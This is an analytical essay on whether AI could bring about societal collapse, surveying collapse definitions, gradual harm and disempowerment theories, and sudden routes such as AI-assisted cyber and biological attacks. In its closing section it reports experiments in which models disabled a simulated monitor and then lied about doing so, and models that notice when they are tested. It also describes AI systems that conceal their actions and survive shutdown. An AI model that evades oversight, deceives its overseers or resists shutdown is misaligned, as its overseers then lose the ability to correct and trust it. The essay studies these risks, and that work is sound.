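# Could AI cause societal collapse? The case for the risk, the case that it is a fashionable fear, and the effect of apocalyptic framing on policy

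## What counts as societal collapse, and what the dispute is about

Societal collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of a society's political, economic and social complexity, in which government, long-distance trade, cities and specialised work shrink or vanish together. Historians and archaeologists mostly apply the term to cases in the distant past, such as the western Roman Empire, the Maya cities of Central America and the Bronze Age kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean. In recent years it has also entered arguments about artificial intelligence. Some AI researchers and company heads warn that the technology could destroy social order, or humanity itself. Critics answer that the warnings overstate what AI can do, repeat older prophecies that failed, or serve the interests of the people who give them. The two sides often use the same words for different events.

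### Structure or welfare

Many later writers start from the American archaeologist Joseph Tainter's definition of collapse. His 1988 book, quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*, defined it as the "rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity means ranks, officials, occupations, trade links and central control. "Rapid" means within a few decades at most, and "established" means that the level had lasted more than a generation or two, so an empire that fell apart soon after its founding would not count. Tainter saw collapse as fundamentally a political event, though art, wealth and population may shrink as well.

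In *Collapse*, the geographer Jared Diamond (2011) defines societal collapse as a drastic fall in population, in political, economic or social complexity, or in both, over a considerable area and for an extended time. A plague that killed half a country's people but left its courts and markets working would therefore be a collapse under Diamond's definition but not under Tainter's. Diamond admits that his threshold is arbitrary. He excludes the ordinary ups and downs of any society, the overthrow of one elite by another, and conquest by a neighbour that leaves the region as populous and complex as before.

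In *Goliath's Curse*, Luke Kemp (2025), a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), treats a society as a set of power structures that control decisions, resources, violence and information, all amplified by the size of the population under control. Each can fail alone. When a government falls apart, that is state collapse; when an economy does, it is economic collapse (Kemp's example is the Great Depression); and when a large share of the people die, it is population collapse. Kemp reserves "societal collapse" for when all of these crumble together, fairly quickly and for a long time.

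None of these definitions implies that collapse is necessarily bad, which some philosophers consider a fault. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo point out in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* that the end of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century was a collapse on a structural definition, though most people would celebrate it. They propose instead that a society collapses when it loses, in a way that is hard to reverse, its collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives a similar definition with two parts, a variable that declines (the capacity to provide food, housing and security) and a threshold below which basic functions fail.

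The two definitions can give different answers about the Classic Maya. Scholars agree that the Maya's divine kings had lost most of their power by about 1000 CE. Under the structural definition, that loss is nearly enough to establish a collapse. Under the welfare definition, Maya society collapsed if people starved or died in wars, but adapted if they left for better land. The structural definition is more useful for a factual dispute about AI because it leaves open how much harm a collapse does, which is one of the things in dispute.

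### Rome, and whether collapse is always a disaster

The western Roman Empire broke up into rival kingdoms in under a century. The city of Rome shrank from around a million people to about 30,000. Kemp imagines a woman born in Roman Britain in 360 CE, in a market town with coinage, Latin and soldiers. By sixty, she would have been living in a country with no large towns, currency or Roman administrators. Over the same years, a landowner in southern France might have noticed little beyond a change in who collected his taxes. The eastern half of the empire lasted roughly another thousand years, and the city of Rome now has 2.8 million people.

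Some societies never recover from collapse. Cahokia, a city of earthen pyramids on the Mississippi, held 10,000 to 15,000 people in the late eleventh century and lost half of them within fifty years. A little over a century later, the city and the land for hundreds of kilometres to its south-east were empty, and nobody rebuilt the city.

Kemp claims that many collapses did ordinary people no harm, or did them good. He argues that most early states taxed, conscripted and enslaved their subjects and gave little back. This is hard to see in the sources because palaces, monuments and written records come from the richest few, who had most to lose. Part of the evidence comes from skeletons. *Humanity’s Endgame*, Wismayer's magazine profile of Kemp, reports that by the end of the western Roman empire people were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been had earlier trends continued, and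 that heights in the Mediterranean began to recover only after Rome's decline.

Kemp's modern example is Somalia, whose central government fell in 1991 with the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre. A decade later, maternal deaths had dropped by 30 per cent, infant mortality by 24 per cent and extreme poverty by almost 20 per cent. Somalis had also gained relative to neighbouring Kenya, Djibouti and Ethiopia on most measures, but school enrolment and adult literacy had got worse.

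This evidence is enough to discredit the idea that collapse always brings ruin, but it is weaker proof that people gained. The eight centimetres are the difference between actual skeletons and a projected trend. Survivors of a disaster may also eat better simply because fewer people share the land. The Black Death killed up to half of Europe and in time reduced inequality, but that did not benefit the people it killed. The Somali comparison is between the last years of a brutal regime and conditions ten years later, so it leaves out the war and famine of the early 1990s. Kemp also acknowledges that people who leave a city for the countryside leave few traces, so archaeologists often cannot tell whether a missing population died or moved.

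Kemp does not say that collapse is generally benign, either. *The people's history of collapse*, a summary of the book, notes that regions that had specialised in one crop for an imperial market suffered badly once long-distance trade stopped. CSER's *Civilisational collapse has a bright past* (2019), which excerpts an earlier essay by Kemp, gives grimmer modern examples, including the 100,000 deaths in Iraq in the first year and a half after the invasion.

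### Why a modern collapse might be worse

Kemp expects the next large collapse to be far worse than past ones, mainly because most people can no longer fall back on the land. An ice-age forager in Europe used about 4,000 calories of energy a day, including food, fuel and all other uses, while the average European now uses about 230,000. Past collapses usually hit towns harder than the countryside, and since 2007–8 more than half of humanity has lived in towns. Wheat, rice and maize supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy. Tainter regarded many ancient collapses as a sensible way to shed costly institutions, but he also made an exception for industrial societies, where most people cannot grow their own food.

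Nuclear weapons and global connections add to the danger. The world now has around 10,000 nuclear warheads, and Rome had none when it collapsed. Earlier collapses also stayed where they happened. Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse*, a report on a talk Kemp gave in April 2026, says that a crisis in ancient North America could not reach Europe. Kemp calls the modern predicament a "rungless ladder", on which every step up lengthens the fall.

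These reasons suggest that a modern collapse would be severe, but they don't yet show that one is likely, and there is no past collapse of a whole industrial world to test them against. Diamond observes that technology and globalisation lower the risk in some ways, including through modern medicine and wider knowledge, and raise it in others. He expected a milder outcome than Kemp, and thought a future of much lower living standards and chronically higher risks far more probable than extinction or an apocalyptic end to industrial civilisation. Kemp lists AI among the newer and "more hypothetical" threats, behind nuclear war and climate change, which researchers have studied for longer.

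### What collapse is not

A recession falls well short of collapse. In a passage in RealKM's *Collapse*, Diamond says most people would not use the word for the American downturn of 2008, or even for the temporary fall in Ireland's population during the potato famine of 1846–51. Output or population fell, but the society's institutions kept working or recovered.

State failure is the loss of central government, and it can happen while families, markets, religious bodies and local authorities keep going. Writers disagree about when it amounts to societal collapse. Diamond counts Somalia among modern collapses, while Kemp sees it primarily as a failed state whose citizens were better off without the state. All earlier states have ended, after 326 years on average by Kemp's count, and most did so without a societal collapse.

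Extinction lies at the other end of the scale, with many lesser disasters in between. In *Climate Endgame*, a paper on worst-case climate change, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) define a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, within years or decades. They concede that the figure is partly arbitrary. A catastrophe of that size would leave some six billion people alive. The fall of the western Roman Empire was a societal collapse but came nowhere near this threshold.

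Existential catastrophe is a wider term than extinction. It also covers any permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *The existential risk space of climate change* describes his definition as typical of the field. Kemp and colleagues find it too ambiguous for scientific work, because using it requires agreement on what humanity's potential is. An existential catastrophe might also happen without a collapse. Kemp worries about a "Silicon Goliath", a future in which algorithmic systems crush democracy and freedom. If such an order became permanent, it might well be an existential catastrophe, even though the state would be stronger and more complex than ever. The fall of Rome, by contrast, was a collapse that did little damage to humanity's long-term future.

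Much of the public argument about AI concerns extinction, and people on both sides switch between extinction and collapse as if they were the same. Showing that no machine is about to kill everyone does not show that power grids, banks and courts are safe, nor would damage to those institutions mean that humanity will end. Collapse requires much less damage than extinction and, unlike human extinction, has precedents to study. Because societies have sometimes recovered from collapse, stored food, local skills and backup systems are worth paying for as protection against it, though not against extinction. Kemp and colleagues warn that collapse could still lead to extinction, because a weakened world may be unable to recover from a second disaster, such as a nuclear war, that it could otherwise have survived.

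Writers on AI describe a sudden route to collapse and a gradual one. On the sudden route, one large event or a short chain of events brings society down, such as an attack on essential infrastructure that governments cannot contain. On the gradual route, smaller changes build up. They could weaken society until a modest shock brings it down, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the accumulative hypothesis, or they could leave people without influence over the institutions around them.

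### How the quarrel began, and its two questions

Two short public documents from 2023 shaped the dispute. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did so. The dangers listed in the letter included propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and loss of control over civilisation. Several of these are closer to the gradual route to collapse than to extinction.

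In May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, issued a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists and public figures signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who were leading efforts to build the technology. Kemp finds it strange that they signed, as did many others. The statement was easy to remember but included no explanation of how AI could cause extinction. From then on, supporters and critics argued largely about extinction and the signatories' motives. The dispute revived in September 2026 around Jacob Coxon's resignation.

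The dispute has always contained two questions. One is whether AI could cause a collapse, which depends on how the systems behave, how institutions work and how well societies repair damage. The other is how talk of collapse affects public opinion and policy, including whether it prompts useful precautions, crowds out other concerns or helps particular companies. Answering one does not answer the other, because a government can pass bad laws in response to a real danger, or respond to a false alarm by fixing something that needed fixing anyway.

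A self-serving account of collapse can be partly true and partly exaggerated. Ankhtifi governed a province in southern Egypt around the end of the Old Kingdom, some four thousand years ago. The inscription in his tomb describes royal order breaking down and a famine so severe that people ate their children, and it presents him as the saviour of his region. Provincial governors gained power as the pharaoh lost it, and the disaster supported Ankhtifi's claim to have saved his people. From the archaeology, Kemp concludes that there probably was a drought, that the pharaoh did lose power and that conflict seems to have increased. But there is little sign of mass starvation or cannibalism, and ordinary people's graves became richer. Ankhtifi had the same motive for the accurate and exaggerated parts of his account, so archaeologists had to compare the inscription with the graves to tell them apart.

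## The case that AI could wear social order down gradually

Most warnings that AI could destroy humanity describe a sudden catastrophe, usually one in which a superintelligent system, far more capable than any person, seizes control or kills people in pursuit of some other goal. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and argues that it leaves out a gradual route. In her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms that researchers usually treat as ethical or social problems, such as disinformation, lost jobs and intrusive surveillance, build up until a modest shock is fatal. The hypothesis doesn't require a superintelligence or anyone who intends the result.

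### How small harms could add up

The process starts with local damage that people can still repair. For instance, a fault in one AI model disrupts the services that depend on it, or forged videos spoil an election.

The harms then interact. A system that uses another system's output builds on that system's errors, and trouble in the economy spreads to politics and the military. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, gives a simple example in which automation causes mass unemployment, which then causes political instability. Chin also draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that minor failures in complex, tightly connected systems can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to work as intended.

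Resilience falls as the damage builds up. In farming, for example, better results can hide the loss. Farms that rely on AI for irrigation, pest control and deliveries may do well in normal years. But *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that one failure could spread quickly through such a food system, and that communities may lose the local knowledge they would need to cope. A food and water specialist in the study attributes resilience to a diversity of crops and techniques.

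A triggering event, which may be modest and unrelated to AI, then starts a cascade. A failure in one weakened institution causes failures in others, and each failure makes the rest harder to repair. Kasirzadeh compares the change to a glass that holds under rising pressure until it shatters.

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ people, machines or both, shows how gradual improvements in AI could have sudden effects. As AI improves, mixed firms first replace their workers a few at a time, so unemployment climbs slowly. If the economy has already split into machine-only and human-only firms, a small further improvement can wipe out the human-only firms all at once. The model proves that such a jump is possible under its assumptions, but it doesn't show whether any real economy is close to one.

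Gradual harms are also easy to overlook. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies the idea of accumulating harm to people's everyday use of AI. It points out that an engineered plague is easier to imagine than damage spread over millions of ordinary conversations. That is a fair reason to look for such harm, but the difficulty of noticing it also makes the hypothesis hard to disprove, because a supporter can interpret a decade without visible harm as one of hidden decline.

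### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment set in 2040, when AI assistants and internet-connected devices run much of daily life. She calls it "perfect storm MISTER", after the initials of its component risks.

The first is manipulation. AI systems tailor propaganda to each person and adjust it as that person responds, and each success makes the next one easier. Forgeries become so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible.

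Insecurity takes three forms. Criminals hijack household devices, even mirrors and refrigerators, and use large numbers of them to attack power grids. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People lose the ability to tell genuine documents, or messages from their own friends, from imitations. For the biological threat, Kasirzadeh cites a real 2022 study in which a drug company tested whether its software could design poisons similar to the nerve agent VX. But that study concerned chemicals, and making a pathogen is a different problem.

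Surveillance and the loss of trust that goes with it spread from authoritarian states to democracies. In Greece, a phone-hacking campaign targeted opposition politicians, and in Poland, Pegasus spyware was used against activists. People censor themselves when they suspect the state is watching them, even if it isn't.

The economy of 2040 is in the worst state of all. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared. A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, has fallen short because companies resist the taxes that would fund it. The richest 0.1 per cent own over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. An American and a Chinese bloc have split the world's trade and technology between them. Trading algorithms magnify market swings.

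The last component, rights infringement, overlaps heavily with surveillance. It covers the loss of privacy and free expression, and discriminatory profiling by unaccountable systems.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. Years of forgeries have left people too divided and distrustful to cooperate on restoring order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make more errors in the confusion. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

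The story helps show how the harms might interact, but its figures are invented and Kasirzadeh doesn't offer a probability. It also poorly illustrates her most distinctive claim, that a modest shock could be enough, because blackouts on three continents at once would be a disaster for a healthy society too. A regional power cut or the failure of one large bank would have been a better example, because countries now get through such shocks.

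It is also doubtful that the collapse would be permanent, which an existential catastrophe has to be. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency. The pandemic showed that a shock can reach every country, but most economies were growing again within two years, so it is not evidence that the damage would be permanent. The accumulative hypothesis therefore makes a stronger case for societal collapse than for existential catastrophe, and Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker reading in which the result is catastrophic but not existential.

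Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is a reason to set up monitoring, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She also calls for computer simulations and leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. The hypothesis describes a mechanism but does not yet measure it, and whether the harms seen so far are accumulating is a separate question. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh uses the hypothesis more modestly, as evidence that debates about AI safety consider too few ways a catastrophe could happen.

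### An invented example

Some invented numbers make the mechanism easier to follow. They are not estimates of any real society.

Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 points. Each year AI-related harms remove 8 points and repairs restore 5, so resilience falls by 3. If it drops below 40, the society collapses. Suppose also a shock, such as a financial crisis, would remove 30 points at once.

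At the start, the shock would cut resilience from 100 to 70, and the society would survive. After ten years without a shock, resilience has fallen to 70, and the same shock would cut it to 40, the lowest level the society can survive. In year 11 resilience is 67, and the shock would cut it to 37, causing collapse. With no shock at all, the society would collapse in year 21.

The shock is the same size in year 10 and in year 11, and the society looks much the same from outside, so an investigator who studied only the final crisis would blame that crisis. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), a mathematical model of how reliance on AI affects the capacity to adapt, similarly concludes that current performance is a poor guide to how well a system would cope with changed conditions. The collapse threshold in that model follows from its equations,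 whereas the figure of 40 here is an assumption.

The result depends almost entirely on the rate of repair, as a few variations show.

| Yearly damage | Yearly repair | Course of resilience | When a 30-point shock is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | Falls by 3 a year | From year 11 |
| 8 | 8 | Stays at 100 | Never |
| 8 | 5, plus 1 for every 10 points lost so far | Falls ever more slowly towards 70 | Never |
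| 10 | 5 | Falls by 5 a year | From year 7 |

If repair matches the damage from the beginning, the decline never starts. In the third case, people repair more as things get worse, which alone keeps a 30-point shock survivable permanently, though a 35-point shock would still become fatal in time. So the accumulative hypothesis needs both a long list of harms and a reason why repair would not keep up.

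### Losing influence without a collapse

Gradual disempowerment is the other main account of slow damage from AI, and it ends differently. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their institutions without any triggering event. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Large social systems such as economies and governments serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
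2. Two things keep them in line. People steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
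6. If the drift goes far enough in several systems at once, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence events, and this would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A government needs workers who pay taxes, officials who carry out its orders, and soldiers. All of them can strike, emigrate or refuse, which gives ordinary people some power even where nobody votes. Firms also need employees and have to pay them. People rarely notice this dependence because every society has had it.

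The closest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on income from oil or another resource and so needs little from its citizens. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that a state that taxes AI capital instead of wages would similarly lose its incentive to look after its people, and proposes taxing AI use before that happens. The paper names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich countries whose governments spend oil money on public jobs and subsidies. Their citizens do lack a say in how the country is run, so the parallel is better evidence that people would lose political influence than that they would become poor.

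The economy, culture and the state can each weaken human control over the other two. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to lobby for looser rules. A government that no longer depends on wage taxes has less reason to refuse those companies. AI-made films, news and companions can make it seem normal to hand more decisions to AI, which affects what voters demand and what customers buy. Culture may also lose an old safeguard. Ways of life that left their followers unable to work have tended to die out with them, but they could survive if machines did the work.

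*Memetic Capture* (2026) goes further and says the spiral starts with culture, because people get from culture the values they use to govern everything else. Its main evidence is the claim that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, which it treats as settled based on a single source from 2014. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on a particular starting point, since trouble could begin in any of the three systems and spread.

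It is also hard to use one system to rescue another. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people stay fed, but they depend on the state more than they did when they could earn a wage. If the government stops the payments, people who live entirely on them can't fall back on paid work.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but their share of wealth and influence shrinks until they no longer affect the main decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they can't reliably get even what they need to live, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and materials. The paper compares people in the extreme case to cattle on an industrial farm, which have no say in how it is run.

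Neither absolute nor relative disempowerment need look like a collapse while it is happening. Output could grow every year, and the state and economy could become more complex, which is the opposite of what Tainter means by collapse. Under the welfare definition, absolute disempowerment would count as a collapse, but relative disempowerment would not. The usual warning signs of collapse, such as falling production or a failing government, would therefore do little to help detect either kind.

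People constantly hand decisions to others while keeping the power to change the rules or take the decisions back, so delegation alone isn't disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic means of getting it back. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, similarly distinguishes a conversation that distorts one person's beliefs or choices from the lasting, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Heavy reliance on AI is therefore only weak evidence that people are losing control of their society.

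Critics also dispute who would lose influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, accepts that most people could lose it without anyone seizing power, but finds little reason to think that everyone would, provided that AI systems do what their owners want. If machines do all the work, the income goes to the people who own them. Competition may force those owners to let AI run the business, but not to give it the profits. The likely result would be an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

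Kulveit and colleagues would answer that formal authority may mean little. Politicians might go on passing laws that AI systems draft, interpret and carry out, without really understanding what they are approving. To someone who has lost a job and any political influence, a society where a few owners hold power may feel much like one where nobody does, but the two call for different remedies. The obvious response to a few owners holding power is to spread ownership and strengthen democratic control, but if nobody holds it, new owners would be as helpless as the old ones.

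Another critic, Matthew Barnett, questions whether the loss would be bad at all. In a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, he observes that the aristocracy lost much of its influence because of the industrial revolution and that few people now regret it. This is a good argument against treating every loss of relative power as a disaster, but the aristocrats lost their influence to other people. Whether losing influence to machines would be equally harmless depends on how people fared afterwards and on whether the machines' own interests matter morally.

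*preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, also a forum post, objects from the opposite direction, doubting that today's institutions serve people as well as the first claim assumes. If they don't, people have less to lose, but the problem is also harder to fix, since most proposed remedies rely on institutions that can still notice and correct mistakes.

### Resistance and repair

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticises both accounts for leaving out how people would react. He argues that they include only positive feedback, which strengthens a change already under way, and no negative feedback, which counteracts a change as a thermostat does. In both accounts, society slides towards disaster without real opposition, because nobody organises, changes their mind about the technology or fights over it.

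History suggests that people would do all of these. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machinery in 1811–12, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win protection against AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy to put them on different paths from America, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely.

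The first row of the invented table is the kind of story Jedlička objects to, because repair stays at 5 however bad things get. In the third row, people respond to the damage, so the decline levels off. Anyone who predicts collapse has to explain why the first row is more realistic than the third.

Jedlička's charge is too sweeping. Kasirzadeh includes temporary recoveries in her diagram of the gradual path, and in a footnote she mentions the point at which negative feedback can no longer contain an escalating process. In her account, citizens also resist surveillance, but the government responds with more of it, which makes matters worse. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and argue that a state with automated security forces would have less to fear from it. The fair criticism is that neither account specifies when the corrective forces would win.

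Jedlička's history doesn't settle that either. The Luddites and the Swing rioters show that people resist, but the machines spread anyway, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effect of such revolts was often short-lived. A failed revolt may even strengthen the existing order for decades. Jedlička also acknowledges survivorship bias in the record. Past societies often corrected themselves, but none faced machines that might outthink them.

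Resistance also does not always bring repair. A strike that wins retraining for displaced workers adds to repair, while sabotage and a violent crackdown add to the damage. In the last row of the table, conflict raises the yearly damage from 8 points to 10, and the 30-point shock becomes fatal in year 7 instead of year 11. Jedlička would probably not object, having argued that the gradual accounts are too smooth and that there will be more conflict than they describe. The critique makes an unopposed slide less likely, but it does not necessarily make collapse less likely.

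### Expectation as a cause

Jedlička's most original suggestion is that the expectation of advanced AI could do the damage before the technology arrives. The process would resemble a bank run. A sound bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone on the same day. If a false rumour spreads that it is about to fail, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank does fail. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy.

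Writers on AI use "technological singularity" for a point at which machine intelligence advances so far that it transforms society. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in social life that happens because people believe the technological one is near. The reaction has to be strong enough to change how AI develops or who controls it, so protest or slow regulation would not qualify. It might come from a struggle between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has pushed aside, or from a confrontation between states that each fear the other will reach the technological singularity first.

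This kind of collapse wouldn't require especially capable AI. It could happen even if the technology spreads slowly, as proponents of the ordinary-technology view expect, provided enough people believed otherwise. In the invented example, the 30-point shock would come from panic.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder effect of the same type. If firms and families expect AI to take over skilled work, they may stop paying for training, and the resulting shortage of skilled people speeds up the replacement. But expecting an outcome can also prevent it. Jedlička lists as one possibility that people who fear a technological singularity press for limits that stop it from happening.

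The comparison with a bank run has limits. A run is dangerous because the bank doesn't have enough cash for everyone, so even a customer who believes it is sound has good reason to withdraw before the others do. Most beliefs about AI don't create that pressure. A student who gives up accountancy for fear of automation doesn't force other students to do the same. An arms race is more like a bank run, because a government that doubts the rumours may still be afraid to wait while its rival acts on them. Jedlička admits that the paper does not specify what conditions make each mechanism decisive, so the idea explains how a self-fulfilling collapse could happen but not how likely one is.

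### Whether competition defeats resistance

Kulveit and colleagues' reply to Jedlička is that competition can defeat resistance. People may well object to handing work and decisions to AI, but those who hold out will lose to those who don't. For example, one delivery company might have a manager approve every change of route, while a rival lets an AI system decide within seconds. If the system is good enough, the rival is cheaper and faster, and customers move to it. The first company must then copy its rival or close. People lose control of these decisions even though nobody wanted that, and the managers who tried to keep control lose their jobs.

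The same pressure applies to governments. In the example, a country might have to tax its AI companies or slow their growth to raise repair from 5 points to 8. If its rivals do neither, it may fall behind them in trade or military strength before the benefits arrive. Resistance may also get harder with time. Workers can't hurt a firm by striking if it no longer needs them. In a 2026 paper summarised in *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, Subramanyam Sahoo argues that people who delegate more and more to AI lose the skills they would need to take the work back.

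This reply is strongest for firms in an open market. It is weaker where one authority can bind all the competitors, since no company loses customers to its rivals over a safety rule they all have to obey. No such authority exists between countries. Even so, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes coordination as fairly easy, because only a few states and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and none of their leaders wants to lose power. The post also sketches a less hopeful case, with some twenty leading AI companies and several rival blocs, in which people adopt beliefs that excuse their actions and treat warnings as attacks.

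The same post argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond once it becomes visible. That is true only if people act early enough. Suppose the society in the example notices its decline in year 15, when resilience is down to 55, and immediately raises repair to match the damage. Resilience would stay at 55, and a 30-point shock would still be fatal. To become safe from that shock again, the society would have to repair 10 points a year against 8 points of damage for eight years.

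## The case that AI could break social order suddenly

In a sudden collapse, people might have days or weeks to respond instead of years. Such a collapse could begin if people used AI to attack essential services or spread disease, if a failure spread through systems that depend on one another, or if humans lost control of very capable AI systems.

Each of these routes leads to collapse only if every step in it happens. Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki, in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist that evidence for one step is not evidence for the rest. If, for illustration, a route had five steps, each with an even chance of happening once the previous one had, it would have about a 3 per cent chance of leading to collapse. Three separate routes of that kind would together have about a 9 per cent chance, so a good argument against one of them would leave most of the danger.

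*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an official assessment. It grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, and more than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries. Its evidence stops in December 2025, so some of its statements about what AI can't do are already out of date.

### Deliberate misuse

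So far, people with the skill to kill on a huge scale have rarely wanted to, and people who wanted to have rarely had the skill. AI could supply it. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, warn that one motivated person with AI's help might do what used to take a team of experts and a great deal of money. For an attack of this kind to bring down a society, all of the following would have to happen:

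1. Somebody wants to cause mass harm, and the authorities don't stop them in time.
2. AI gives them an ability they would otherwise lack, in spite of the developer's safeguards.
3. They overcome the practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials or getting into well-defended networks.
4. The attack spreads faster than defenders can contain it.
5. The damage reaches so many institutions, and lasts so long, that people can't repair it.

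There is strong evidence that AI helps cyberattackers. In a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, one AI system found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 an AI company disclosed that attackers had used its models to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a break-in, with people making only the main decisions. Bengio and colleagues knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, but the security incidents of 2026 have made that finding out of date. It remains unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more, since companies can use the same tools to find flaws and fix them.

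The evidence on engineered disease is more mixed. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of specialists at solving problems with virology experiments. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. But a novice with good advice still needs equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. Early trials found little or no difference between people who had AI and people who had only the internet. A later trial, using AI without the usual safeguards, found that it helped substantially, though only on tasks that stood in for making a weapon. A survey of 375 specialised biological AI tools found that only 3 per cent had any safeguards.

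Most cyberattacks leave power stations standing and their engineers alive, so the outcome depends on how quickly the engineers can restart the stations. A pandemic started by an attack would also leave the equipment intact, but it would take away the people who run it, through illness, death or fear of going to work. A disease could therefore do more harm to institutions than its death toll suggests if it kept enough drivers, nurses and grid engineers at home at the same time.

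### Failures that spread

Linked systems can fail together without anyone intending it. Suppose ten electricity companies each use their own software to balance supply and demand, and each program has a 1 in 100 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance of all ten happening on the same day is 1 in 100 billion billion. If the companies all rely on one AI model with the same failure rate, and a fault in it affects them all, the chance is 1 in 100. The Sienickis warn that failures may become correlated in this way as essential institutions come to share the same models and infrastructure.

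A shared fault would cause a collapse only if three other conditions were met. The fault would have to spread from electricity to water, payments and transport before anyone could isolate it. The older manual methods would have to be unusable, because the equipment was gone or nobody remembered how to work it. And the outage would have to last until food and fuel ran short.

Two accidents, neither caused by modern AI, brought sudden disruption but not a breakdown of social order. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. Technicians had most of the machines working again within days, often by deleting a single file by hand. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent. Prices recovered most of the loss within half an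 hour, after trading in one futures market paused for five seconds.

In both cases the trouble spread very fast, but people or simple safety devices could still stop it. This route is therefore most plausible where people have already lost the skills to make repairs after years of relying on AI. It also has the least data behind it of any route. The Sienickis describe how such a failure could unfold but don't estimate how likely it is.

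### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. They list three conditions for this. The systems must be able to undermine human control, for example by concealing their actions, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut them down. The systems must also tend to use that ability. Finally, people must deploy them where they have the access and permissions to do harm, such as in an energy grid or a cloud computing network. To cause a collapse, the systems must also do widespread damage to essential services, and people must be unable to work around that damage.

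The harmful tendency doesn't require hatred or consciousness. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that matched the intended one only under the conditions of training. Researchers use the term "misalignment" for a mismatch between what a system tends to do and what people intend. The mismatch is harmless in a game, but a similar one in the software that runs a power grid might stay hidden until an emergency.

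Some of the necessary abilities have appeared in laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", the models disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. This is poor evidence of what they would do without that instruction. More worryingly, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test a weaker guide to behaviour in use.

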